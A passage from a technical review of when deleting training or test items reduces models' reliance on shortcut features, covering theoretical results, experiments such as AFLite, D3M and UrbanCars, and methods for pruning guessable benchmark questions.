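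The difficulty of the core signal also matters. Li's model makes the core signal and the shortcut equally easy to learn, which is why it always favors a perfect core signal. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, use a harder core signal. The label depends only on whether two inputs differ, while the shortcut is a single input. They prove that a two-layer neural network learns the shortcut first. If counterexamples are rare enough, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary items and zero on counterexamples, even with roughly as much data as it would need to learn the core signal alone.

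For counterexamples to be "rare enough," their share must shrink faster than 1/log *d* as the number of inputs *d* grows, so the theorem gives no cutoff for a particular dataset. If the share stays constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core signal too, although it doesn't forget the shortcut. Deletion that makes counterexamples much rarer could therefore cause a model to fail even if the evidence fully determines every label.

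The same deletion rule can remove counterexamples from one dataset and preserve them in another. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) balanced the classes in several datasets by randomly deleting items from the larger ones. On Waterbirds, this lowered worst-group accuracy. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.31 to 1, and the few images of landbirds on water belong to the larger class, so balancing cut them from about 184 to about 56. On CelebA, where the rare blond men belong to the smaller class, balancing kept all of them, raised their share of the data and improved worst-group accuracy.

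The Waterbirds result also shows a limit of Li's model. The two kinds of counterexample together made up about 5% of the training images both before and after the deletion, so ρ̄ hardly changed. The harm seems to have come from having fewer examples of a rare group, which Li's model can't represent because it assumes unlimited data.

### Losing coverage of the test population

Deleting a group can raise test error even if it doesn't change how much the model relies on a shortcut, because models usually do worse on kinds of items they rarely or never saw in training. The test may contain many such items.

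Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the error on group *g* as:

error_g ≈ σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group, *n* is the total from all groups, and the other symbols are constants that the researchers fit to data. The first term is the error that only more examples from the same group can reduce, the second is the error that more examples from any group can reduce, and δ_g is the error that remains no matter how much data is added.

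How much deleting a group raises the error depends on which term is larger. In a set of animal and vehicle pictures, Rolf and colleagues found that nearly all of the reducible error was in the first term. For animals the fitted exponent *p* was 0.47, so cutting the number of animal pictures to a tenth would roughly triple that part of the error, and extra vehicle pictures would barely help. For book reviews, grouped into history and fantasy, the total number of reviews mattered more, so deleting one group would probably raise the error less. These estimates are rough, and the formula applies only above a minimum group size, which was 500 pictures for the animals and vehicles, so it can't give the error after a complete deletion.

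The formula does support shrinking large groups, but not deleting a group completely. If two groups differ only in size and *p* is 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of the test population should get about 19% of a fixed training budget to minimize average error. In the experiments with animals and vehicles, average error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training data.

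Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, distinguish spurious correlation, where an attribute is present in training but misleadingly linked to the label, from *attribute generalization*, where the attribute is completely absent from training. Deleting every yes/no question from the invented benchmark would replace the first problem with the second, because the model would lose the "yes" rule but also get no training on such questions. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms and found that existing methods helped with some kinds of shift and not others, so a method that works well on spurious correlations may not work on attribute generalization.

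More data from the remaining groups won't necessarily help either. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves that a learner can see infinitely many kinds of training item and still fail if none of them reveals a distinction the test depends on. In the invented benchmark, the name-and-date questions might teach a model to read the passages, and this could carry over to yes/no questions, but that would have to be tested.

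### A second shortcut takes over

Real datasets often have more than one shortcut, and weakening one can make a model more vulnerable to another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses this effect for *label-preserving edits*, such as replacing the background of a photograph without changing the bird. Such edits make the shortcut useless for predicting the label but, unlike deletion, keep the edited items in the dataset.

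In Alavi's model, the classifier takes a weighted vote of the core signal and the shortcuts. For logistic regression, each feature's weight is the log-odds that it matches the label in training, log(*r*/(1 − *r*)), where *r* is the probability of a match. The classifier gets an item right when the features that point to the right label have more total weight than those that point to the wrong one. An edit that randomizes a shortcut during training reduces its weight to zero.

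As an invented example, consider bird photographs in which the core signal matches the label 80% of the time, the background 90% and a watermark 75%. Their weights are about 1.39, 2.20 and 1.10. If the core signal points to the right label, the totals are:

| | Only the background misleads | Only the watermark misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.29 | 2.48 | −1.91 |
| Watermark randomized | −0.81 | 3.58 | −0.81 |
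| Background randomized | 2.48 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Without edits, the classifier correctly labels photographs with a misleading background only because the watermark and the core signal together outweigh the background. Randomizing the watermark removes its support, and the classifier mislabels those photographs. Randomizing the background instead lets the classifier label every group correctly, even though the watermark is still a shortcut, because the core signal outweighs it.

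Alavi proves that in this model, covering more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy on particular groups. Experiments with real photographs gave similar results. Alavi pasted birds onto backgrounds that matched the label 95% of the time and added watermarks that matched it 90% of the time. Randomizing the background lowered accuracy on the group with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomizing the watermark lowered accuracy on the group with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background randomized, 85.8% with the watermark randomized, and 98.2% with both randomized.

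The side effects were much larger when the core signal was weak. In a task with cats, dogs and four artificial shortcuts, randomizing a helpful shortcut while another still misled the model lowered accuracy by 32.7 points on average. Further edits also lowered accuracy by 8.5 points in groups whose misleading shortcuts had all been randomized, contrary to the prediction that they would have no effect. Alavi attributes this loss to images where the core signal was wrong and the model had relied on the remaining shortcuts to classify them correctly.

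The guarantee for the worst group doesn't apply to deletion. An edit can weaken one shortcut without changing the others, but deleting a group changes the average correlation of every shortcut. Suppose a dataset has two groups of equal size. In the first, shortcut 1 has a correlation of 0.9 with the label and shortcut 2 has −0.5. In the second, the correlations are 0.1 and 0.7. Deleting the first group lowers the average correlation of shortcut 1 from 0.5 to 0.1 but raises that of shortcut 2 from 0.1 to 0.7, so an auditor who checked only shortcut 1 would conclude that the deletion had worked.

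### The theory in favour of discarding data

Some kinds of deletion also have good theoretical support. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) studies *subsampling*, which randomly deletes items from the larger groups until every group is as small as the smallest. Subsampling often improves worst-group accuracy, even though more data usually lowers error.

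Their explanation involves the most extreme items in each group. They analyse a linear *maximum-margin classifier*, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training items on either side, so only those items affect its position. If a group's items follow a bell curve, the most extreme items in a larger sample tend to be further from the average. The largest of *n* draws from a standard bell curve grows roughly like √(2 ln *n*), which is about 4.3 for 10,000 items and 3.0 for 100.

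In Waterbirds, the large groups are landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. Because these groups have more images, their most extreme images lie closer to the boundary and influence it more than the small groups' do. This tilts the boundary toward the one that best separates the two large groups, which depends on the background as well as the bird. Subsampling makes the groups equally spread out and removes the tilt.

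Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that, with high probability, subsampling gives a lower worst-group error than training on all the data when the extremes of the large groups reach far enough beyond those of the small ones. But if the data are bounded, as in a uniform distribution, additional examples barely extend a group's range. The classifier trained on all the data then converges to the right boundary, so subsampling can improve it only a little.

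Their experiments fit the theory reasonably well. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA, where average accuracy fell from 95% to 91%. But the researchers first trained the whole network on all the data, then retrained only its last layer on the balanced subset. The network could still use visual features it had learned from the images they later discarded, so these results don't show what happens when a model never sees those images.

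Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming a linear classifier. They consider two groups that are unequal in training but equally common in the test. In the worst case, no algorithm can reduce its excess error faster than 1/n_min^(1/3), where n_min is the number of training items from the smaller group. More data from the larger group doesn't improve this rate unless the two groups overlap substantially, so deleting the surplus does little harm in that case. In results they collected from earlier work, subsampling came within about 1.3 points of the best method on CelebA and CivilComments, a set of online comments, and did slightly better than the other methods on Waterbirds. On MultiNLI (MNLI), however, its worst-group accuracy was only 68.9%, compared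 with 78.0% for the best method, so the surplus data can be valuable in practice.

Shao's HotpotQA experiment does not meet the assumptions of either theory. Subsampling shrinks the large groups at random and keeps every item from the smallest one, while Shao removed an entire group. This reduced the number of training items from that group to zero, and by Chatterji and colleagues' bound, that number limits performance if the test contains items like the deleted ones.

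Both theories also assume that the researcher knows the relevant groups. Chaudhuri and colleagues define groups by both label and shortcut, so making them equal in size removes the correlation between label and shortcut. Shao chose the group to remove by MPDS, and on synthetic HotpotQA the metadata predicted the labels barely better than always guessing the most common label. Removing a group chosen this way may not weaken the correlation the model was using.

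The most important difference may be that synthetic HotpotQA lacks the core feature that Chaudhuri and colleagues assume. In their setting, this feature relates to the label in the same way in every group, and subsampling works by letting the classifier rely on it. On synthetic HotpotQA, ΔEvi was zero, so there is no sign that the passages supply such a feature. If the labels are independent of the passages, γ is zero in Li's model and the shortcut dominates whenever ρ̄ is positive. Balancing the groups could at best reduce ρ̄ to zero too, which would leave no signal to learn from.

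## Training on filtered data: when deletion helped and when it backfired

In several experiments, researchers deleted part of a training set, retrained the model, and tested it on items where the shortcut fails. Some deletions raised accuracy on those items by tens of percentage points. Others made no difference or moved the errors elsewhere. The most informative experiments include a control that removes examples at random.

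### Deleting items that a simple model can predict

The best-known filter of this kind is AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering". Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it on text and images. For text, it works like this:

1. Train a large language model on a random 10% of the data and set that 10% aside. Use the model to convert each remaining item into a list of numbers.
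2. Split the remaining items at random into a training part and a held-out part. Train a linear classifier on the first and record its predictions on the second. Repeat with many random splits.
3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of its held-out predictions that were correct.
4. Delete the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, but keep any item that scores below a threshold.
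5. Repeat from step 2 on the smaller dataset until few items exceed the threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

The score is a shortcut statistic for single items, and it can be computed without knowing what the shortcut is. If the linear classifier has learned a shortcut, it will usually get the counterexamples wrong, so they receive low scores and stay in the data. But an item can also score high because it is just easy. A stricter version of the filter lowered human accuracy on SNLI from 88.1% to 77.8%, which suggests that it also removed some items that were easy without a shortcut.

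Le Bras and colleagues cut SNLI from 550,000 training pairs to 182,000. They trained RoBERTa-large separately on the full data, the filtered data and a random subset of the same size as the filtered data. They tested each version on HANS, which was built to expose the word-overlap shortcut, and on other sets that probe particular weaknesses. The HANS figures cover only pairs whose hypothesis does not follow from the premise.

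| Test | Full data | Random subset | AFLite subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, same words in a different order | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| HANS, hypothesis is a run of words from the premise | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| HANS, hypothesis is a complete phrase from the premise | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| Diagnostic set, world knowledge | 51.8% | 56.4% | 53.9% |
| Stress test, competence | 77.9% | 68.4% | 79.1% |
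| Stress test, noise | 79.8% | 78.6% | 79.5% |

Training on the filtered data, which had a third as many pairs as the full data, gave better results on HANS. This is probably the clearest success for deleting predictable items, though I would not rely too heavily on the exact figures.

Across five training runs on the filtered data, the standard deviation of scores on these three categories ranged from 3.5 to 15.2 points. A model that had only become less likely to answer "follows" would also have scored higher on them. On the other sets, models trained on the filtered and full data scored within about three points of each other.

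Deleting two-thirds of the pairs at random lowered accuracy in the first HANS category by more than 30 points. A large deletion can therefore raise OOD error considerably even when it doesn't target particular items.

The image results were less favorable. Le Bras and colleagues filtered ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, down to 40% of its size and tested the retrained classifiers on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that such classifiers often misclassify. Filtering roughly halved their strongest model's score, from 20.6% to 10.4%, though training on a random 40% gave a slightly lower 8.5%. Le Bras and colleagues suggest that text models need less data because they start from pretrained language models, while the image classifiers had no comparable pretraining.

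AFLite did worse still on tweets. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used 86,000 tweets labelled toxic or non-toxic. Shortcuts in this dataset include swear words, which are often harmless, and features of African American English. The researchers used either AFLite or DataMaps to select a third of the training tweets to keep. DataMaps sorts items by a model's confidence in the correct label during training, and treats them as "easy" if confidence is consistently high and "hard" if it is consistently low. A false positive is a non-toxic tweet that the retrained model classified as toxic.

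| Training data | Correlation of swear words with toxic label | False positives, tweets with swear words | Correlation of dialect with toxic label | False positives, African American English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 0.67 | 64.7% | 0.41 | 16.8% |
| Random third | 0.67 | 67.2% | 0.40 | 16.7% |
| AFLite third | 0.60 | 68.0% | 0.36 | 16.8% |
| DataMaps, hard third | 0.58 | 62.0% | 0.29 | 13.7% |
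| DataMaps, easy third | 0.77 | 60.3% | 0.53 | 19.5% |

AFLite weakened both correlations in the data, but the retrained model made no fewer false positives than one trained on a random third of the data. The easy subset had the strongest correlation between swear words and toxicity, yet the model trained on it had the fewest false positives on tweets with swear words. An auditor who checked only the filtered data would have ranked these subsets wrongly. Training on the hard subset helped modestly with dialect.

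Zhou and colleagues also tried correcting labels instead of deleting items. They used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. If a tweet was labelled toxic but a classifier classified its translation as harmless, they changed the tweet's label to non-toxic. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. They reviewed a sample of 50 changes and agreed with 84% of them.

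The model trained on the corrected labels had a false positive rate of 12.7% on African American English, lower than any model trained on filtered data. The correlation between dialect and toxicity was still 0.35, higher than in the hard subset. On a separate set of tweets by users whose race was known, this model flagged tweets by African American users 3.7 percentage points more often than tweets by white users. The gap was 5.4 points with the full data and 4.3 with AFLite. Part of the problem seems to have been wrong labels, which a filter can remove but not correct. The false positive rates are also imperfect, because the test labels came from the same annotation process. Zhou and colleagues present the relabelling as a proof of concept and warn against using it in real applications.

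### Deleting items by their estimated effect

A different approach is to estimate how each training item affects accuracy on the groups where the model does worst. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, start with a validation set whose group labels they know. They train 100 models, each on half the training data. From the models' gradients, which describe how small changes to a model would alter its output, they estimate how much each training item raises or lowers confidence in the correct label of each validation item. They average these effects within each group and combine the groups into one score:

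A_i = Σ_g exp(ℓ_g) τ(g)_i / Σ_g exp(ℓ_g)

Here τ(g)_i is the estimated effect of training item *i* on group *g*, and ℓ_g is the original model's average loss on that group. Groups with a higher loss get more weight. The researchers delete every item with a negative score and retrain.

In an invented example, a strong group has a loss of 0.2 and a weak group has a loss of 1.2, which gives them weights of about 0.27 and 0.73. A training item that raises the strong group's margin by 0.3 and lowers the weak group's by 0.2 scores about −0.07, so D3M deletes it. With equal weights, the item would have scored +0.05 and D3M would have kept it.

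Jain and colleagues tested this on CelebA photographs, training models to classify people as young or old. The training set had 40,000 images of young women and old men but only 10,000 of old women and young men, so gender was a shortcut. Balancing the two sets by random deletion would remove 30,000 images. D3M removed about 10,000 and raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 75.6%, while subsampling all the groups to equal size reached 68.5%. D3M also improved worst-group accuracy more efficiently than deleting varying numbers of images at random.

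| Dataset | No deletion | Subsampling | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, age | 56.7% | 68.5% | 75.6% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 45.9% | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| Waterbirds | 57.9% | 85.5% | 87.2% |
| MultiNLI | 67.2% | 67.8% | 76.0% |

D3M's advantage over subsampling was largest on MultiNLI, where subsampling barely helped. Its main drawback, apart from the computation it requires, is that someone must decide which groups matter and label them in the validation set. A variant that infers the groups did about as well on CelebA age and MultiNLI, but scored about six points lower on blond hair and Waterbirds.

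Jain and colleagues ran one experiment that comes close to deleting a high-risk subgroup. In an age-classification dataset, they found that the images that hurt worst-group accuracy were concentrated in certain subgroups, such as "young" people with gray hair and "old" people with bushy eyebrows. Many of these images had annotation errors, such as platinum blond hair recorded as gray. Deleting the five worst subgroups entirely raised worst-group accuracy to 68.4%, 12 points higher than with no deletion. Deleting harmful images individually did seven points better still, presumably because the subgroups also contained useful images. Deleting whole subgroups can therefore work when they are chosen by their measured effect on the worst group.

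Estimated effects aren't always a safe guide, however. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared deletion with other methods on three small synthetic tasks. In the arithmetic task, a model had to decide whether *a* + *b* is at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether *a* is at least 5. Of the 2,000 training items, 70% followed the shortcut rule and the rest followed the true rule. The paper's own method, SART, gives less weight to items whose gradients suggest a shortcut and changes the direction of their updates. The table gives accuracy on test items where the shortcut is wrong.

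| Method | Arithmetic | Financial | Causal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.2% | 28.6% | 26.4% | 19.4% |
| Deleting items the model predicts with over 90% confidence | 26.6% | 68.4% | 68.8% | 54.6% |
| Deleting items with a harmful estimated influence | 50.4% | 23.6% | 69.2% | 47.7% |
| Reweighting alone | – | – | – | 40.1% |
| Full SART | 95.8% | 78.8% | 89.0% | 87.9% |

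Cao and colleagues argue that deleting shortcut items discards useful information. SART's large lead fits this argument, but reweighting alone also keeps every item, and it did worse on average than either kind of deletion. Most of SART's lead therefore depends on combining reweighting with the changed updates. On the financial task, deletion by estimated influence also left the model worse than ordinary training did, so an item's measured effect can be an unreliable guide to whether to delete it.

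The models had only about 3.2 million parameters, and the comparison doesn't include random deletion. The tasks may also be unusually well suited to filtering. If the shortcut rule set the labels for 70% of the items, as the description suggests, some of those labels were wrong. For example, with *a* = 6 and *b* = 1, the shortcut gives "yes" although the sum is only 7. Deleting such an item removes a bad label, and enough correctly labelled items remain to teach the true rule.

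### Deleting a whole class

Wang (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset*, studied an object detector, a model that draws boxes around things in an image and names them, trained on images of six grape diseases. Every box in the training data enclosed a real sign of disease, but the annotators had not applied the same rule to every class. For five diseases, they boxed individual lesions. For mosaic virus, they mostly boxed whole leaves, so the median box covered 43% of the image, compared with between 0.6% and 8% for the other diseases.

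Wang tested the detector on 5,156 photographs of cassava, maize and tomato plants. None contained grapes, so every detection was a false positive. Mosaic virus made up 4.9% of the training boxes but 59% of the false positives. Wang then changed the training data in four ways, retraining the detector each time.

| Change to training data | False boxes, mosaic virus | False boxes, other classes | Total |
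|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,379 | 3,797 | 9,176 |
| Delete the mosaic virus class | 0 | 7,056 | 7,056 |
| Shrink mosaic virus boxes to a quarter of their area | 1,805 | 4,166 | 5,971 |
| Shrink botrytis boxes instead (placebo) | About 2,985 | About 970 | 3,956 |
| Enlarge black rot boxes to whole leaves (reverse test) | 3,718 | 3,714 | 7,432 |

Deleting the mosaic virus class lowered the total number of false detections by 23%. But other classes gained 3,259 false boxes, about 61% of the number that had disappeared. False detections of botrytis rose from 3,537 to 5,350, and those of downy mildew rose from 215 to 1,225. The detector could also no longer identify mosaic virus, a considerable drawback for a partial fix.

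The deletion also removed 10.5% of the training images, because they contained only mosaic virus boxes. Wang didn't delete the same number of images at random for comparison, and treats this run as supporting evidence only. Shrinking the boxes kept every image and produced fewer false positives. Accuracy on the other five diseases stayed within the variation Wang had seen between training runs.

Wang intended the botrytis test as a placebo, to check that altering boxes in one class would not affect false positives in another. Botrytis false positives fell by 84%, but those for mosaic virus fell too, by 44%, even though the mosaic virus boxes had not changed. The botrytis test also had the lowest false-positive total of all the tests.

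In the reverse test, Wang made the black rot boxes about as large and as rare as the mosaic virus boxes. If large boxes attracted false positives, black rot should have started to receive them. It received none, and mosaic virus still accounted for half the total. Wang concludes that box size affects how many false positives a class receives but doesn't determine which class receives them, and it is still unknown what does.

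All four changes lowered the total, including the one that made the annotation coarser. Wang ran each only once and measured the variation between runs for accuracy on grape images, not for false positives on other crops. The difference between 5,971 and 7,056 is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that shrinking works better than deletion. There is stronger evidence that deletion shifted false positives to other classes. False positives in the remaining classes rose by 86% after the deletion, while in the other three runs, false positives in the classes Wang had left unchanged rose by at most 10%.

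Wang also proposes a screening statistic, the median box size of the coarsest class divided by that of a typical class. It is 15.2 for the grape dataset and 2.6 for the dataset of other crops. Like MPDS, it can help detect an unusual dataset but doesn't show what the model has learned. Enlarging the black rot boxes left two classes with almost equally coarse boxes, but the model produced false positives for only one of them.

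### Balancing the wrong thing

Subsampling requires choosing which attribute to balance, and real data may contain a shortcut that nobody has labelled. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the UrbanCars dataset to study this problem. Each image shows a car on a background with another object beside it, and the task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and the object each match the label in 95% of the training images, so a truck might appear on a forest road next to a cow.

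The researchers deleted images at random from the larger groups to balance the background, the object or both. They report the gaps between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy where one or both cues mislead. Subtracting those gaps gives the following accuracies:

| Attribute balanced | In distribution | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
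| Background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |

Each deletion fixed the shortcut it targeted. But balancing the background widened the gap for misleading objects from 11.3 points to 36.4, and balancing the object widened the gap for misleading backgrounds from 15.4 points to 60.2. An auditor who balanced the background and tested only on unusual backgrounds would report complete success. An auditor who looked only at worst-group accuracy would also miss most of the damage, because it improved in all three cases, though only slightly after balancing the object.

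The loss of data probably explains part of this. Balancing one attribute keeps about 10% of the images, because the smaller groups make up 5% of each class. Balancing both keeps about 1%, which may be why in-distribution accuracy fell to 71.1%. Balancing the background left the share of images with a misleading object at 5%, but cut the number of such images by about 90%. Training on a random subset of the same size would have shown how much the loss of data mattered.

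But smaller training sets can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues also tested group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with high error and deletes nothing. When it targeted the background, the gap for misleading objects grew to 26.9 points. When it targeted the object, the gap for misleading backgrounds grew to 31.4 points. Both gaps grew substantially, but less than they did with deletion.

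The same researchers found a natural shortcut in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to the test images lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training on images with altered textures made a classifier less dependent on texture, but the watermark then raised carton accuracy by 36 points instead of 30. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference amounts to three images. This is much weaker evidence than UrbanCars that fixing one shortcut strengthens another, and it comes from editing images rather than deleting them.

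A visible difference between groups can also mislead researchers about which attribute is responsible. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), Alloula, Jones and colleagues modelled their experiments on a chest X-ray classifier that did better for one sex than the other. Earlier attempts to fix this by balancing the data by sex had failed. The classifier was apparently relying on chest drains and wires, which were not equally common in men and women.

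Alloula and colleagues recreated this pattern in four datasets. A shortcut matched the label in 95% of items in one group and 80% in the other, and the label was otherwise unrelated to group. They applied four mitigation methods, varying how they defined the subgroups. Applying the methods to the two visible groups led to worse performance on unbiased test data than using no mitigation in 10 of 16 experiments. Defining subgroups by shortcut and label together improved performance by more than 0.10 in some cases, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

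To explain this, Alloula and colleagues calculated how closely each method could match the training data to the unbiased test data by reweighting subgroups. They used KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. The original training data had a divergence of 0.527, and reweighting the two visible groups couldn't reduce it, because the groups were already equal in size and the shortcut was inside both of them. Reweighting by shortcut and label could reduce it to 0.113, and reweighting by shortcut, label and visible group could reduce it to zero. The lowest divergence a grouping allowed was a good predictor of how well the retrained model did.

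None of these methods deletes data, but the same numbers illustrate how deletion could backfire. A model that relies on the shortcut is less accurate in the group where the shortcut matches the label 80% of the time. Deleting that group would raise the shortcut's overall match with the label from 87.5% to 95%. The accuracy gap would disappear because only one group was left, but retraining would favor the shortcut even more.

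Balancing the data may sometimes be the wrong goal. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained very small transformers to predict whether the sum of five integers is odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest integer is odd or even. They varied how often the shortcut matched the label while keeping the training set at 16,384 items. They then counted the runs that reached 100% accuracy on items where the shortcut is wrong.

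| Model | Shortcut right 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 33% of runs | 7% | 0% |
| Two layers, two attention heads | 0% of runs | 43% | 77% |

The smallest model behaved as the usual advice predicts, but the larger one did best with the least balanced data. Chou and Hoang suggest that the larger model quickly learned the shortcut, after which the items that fit it contributed little to further training. The counterexamples would then have dominated the updates and pushed the model toward the true rule. Their measurements are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

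This is not a good reason to leave shortcuts in place. At 50% the shortcut carries no information, so the model presumably failed because addition was hard to learn and it memorized the training items instead. When Chou and Hoang strengthened the penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs at the 90% setting still reached perfect accuracy at some point, but 15 of those later lost it. The labels also followed the true rule exactly, and even at 90% the training set contained about 1,600 counterexamples to the shortcut. Chou and Hoang varied the mix of items and didn't test deletion, but their result shows that making a shortcut uninformative doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to use the evidence.

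### What separates the successes from the failures

The clearest difference between deletions that helped and those that backfired is whether they kept the counterexamples to the shortcut. AFLite tends to keep them because its linear classifier gets them wrong. D3M deletes examples that hurt the weakest groups, and on the CelebA age task it helped by removing harmful images from the majority groups. When Tu and colleagues deleted a small number of counterexamples from MNLI, accuracy on HANS fell, whereas AFLite's much larger deletion from SNLI raised it. The effect of a deletion is therefore hard to predict from its size without also knowing whether the deleted examples followed the shortcut or contradicted it.

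The method of choosing items also mattered, although the pattern is less clear. D3M chose items by their estimated effect on the weakest groups and improved results on all four of its datasets. AFLite chose them by predictability, which helped on SNLI but did not reduce false positives on the tweets. Predictable items can be redundant, easy or wrongly labelled, and a predictability score doesn't distinguish between these cases. An estimated effect is closer to the quantity that matters, but it depends on good validation data and an accurate estimate, as the failure on Cao and colleagues' financial task suggests. It also covers only the groups in the validation set, so if UrbanCars had labelled only backgrounds, a filter guided by those labels could have made the same mistake as subsampling.

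Whether deletion appears to help can depend on what it is compared with. On ImageNet-A, training on AFLite-filtered data scored 10.4%, which is better than random deletion (8.5%) but worse than the full dataset (20.6%). Comparing AFLite with random deletion tests whether its selection is better than chance, while comparing it with the full dataset tests whether deleting anything was worthwhile. A benchmark maker considering deletion needs both comparisons. The grape and UrbanCars experiments compare deletion only with the full data, so they can't separate the effect of losing particular items from the effect of having fewer.

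Shao's deletion on synthetic HotpotQA resembles the less successful cases because MPDS measures predictability rather than an effect on the items where the model fails, and because Shao reports no random control. It is unknown whether the deleted group contained the counterexamples. In most of the experiments where deletion clearly helped, the remaining items' labels still depended on the evidence, and there is no sign that this was true of synthetic HotpotQA.

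## Deleting questions from the test set

Deleting questions from a test set doesn't change the model, so any change in its score comes from the change in questions. The practice is common. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) starts by cleaning 43 benchmarks that combine text with images. It drops questions that every model answers correctly and questions that a group of models can mostly answer without the image. Together, these make up 30% of the 386,324 items. *DatBench* (2026) reports that models could answer over 70% of the examples in its "General" category without the image.

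### A score is a weighted average

Suppose a test has 400 questions with guessable answers and 600 without, and two models take it.

| | 400 guessable questions | 600 other questions | Full test | After deleting the 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90% | 50% | 66% | 50% |
| Model Y | 70% | 60% | 64% | 60% |

The full score is the average of the two groups' scores, weighted by size. Deleting the guessable questions lowers X's score by 16 points and Y's by 4, so Y overtakes X even though neither model has changed. The new ranking is better if X was guessing, but if X was using the evidence and the 400 questions were merely easy, the deletion hides one of X's strengths.

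Justin Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, gives the general rule for comparing two models. If W is the share of questions deleted, one model's lead over the other on the full test is:

Δ_full = (1 − W) Δ_kept + W Δ_deleted

For example, suppose a filter deletes 54% of a test's questions and one model leads by 5 points on the rest. That model would trail on the full test only if it were more than about 4.3 points behind on the deleted questions. Someone who has only the filtered test can't check whether it is.

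### The Test-set Stress-Test

Brown and colleagues designed their Test-set Stress-Test (TsT) to help benchmark makers find guessable questions before release. It works like this:

1. Split the test set at random into five parts.
2. Fine-tune a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the text and correct answers of four parts, without any images or videos.
3. Score each question in the fifth part. For a multiple-choice question, the score s(x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. For a numerical question, it is a partial-credit measure of how close the model's answer is.
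4. Repeat until every question has a score from a model that didn't train on it.

The average of s(x) is the benchmark's TsT score. Brown and colleagues compare it with the same model's score before fine-tuning, to separate what the model already knew from what it learned from the test. A model may know from pretraining roughly how tall a refrigerator is, but it would have to learn from VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of indoor scenes, that "2" is the answer to more than half of the counting questions.

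| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (indoor videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (objects in images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar (chosen to require the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME (general videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (academic subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench generate their questions from templates, and both have strong patterns. In CV-Bench's depth questions, for example, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them. MMMU shows no such gain, but OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the image. Models seem to guess its answers mostly from general knowledge, which they can use on any benchmark.

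The TsT score is a stress test, since a model in an ordinary evaluation never trains on the benchmark's answers. The score also depends on the setup, and on CV-Bench the gain ranged from about 13 to 18 points across reruns and random splits. Random splits can also put questions about the same scene in both the training and scoring parts, although keeping each scene in one part lowered the VSI-Bench gain only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

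A faster version replaces the language model with a random forest, a simple classifier that uses hand-designed features such as an object's average size in the training parts. On questions about object size, the random forest relied almost entirely on that average and scored 61.4%, against 29.9% for a baseline based on common answers. The dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm in their longest dimension, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so a model can estimate a dishwasher's size almost without the video.

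### Pruning VSI-Bench

Iterative Bias Pruning (IBP) deletes a batch of the questions with the highest scores s(x), reruns the test on the rest, and repeats until it reaches a fixed limit on deletions or no score exceeds a threshold. Like AFLite, it recalculates the scores after each batch because deleting some questions changes how predictable the others are.

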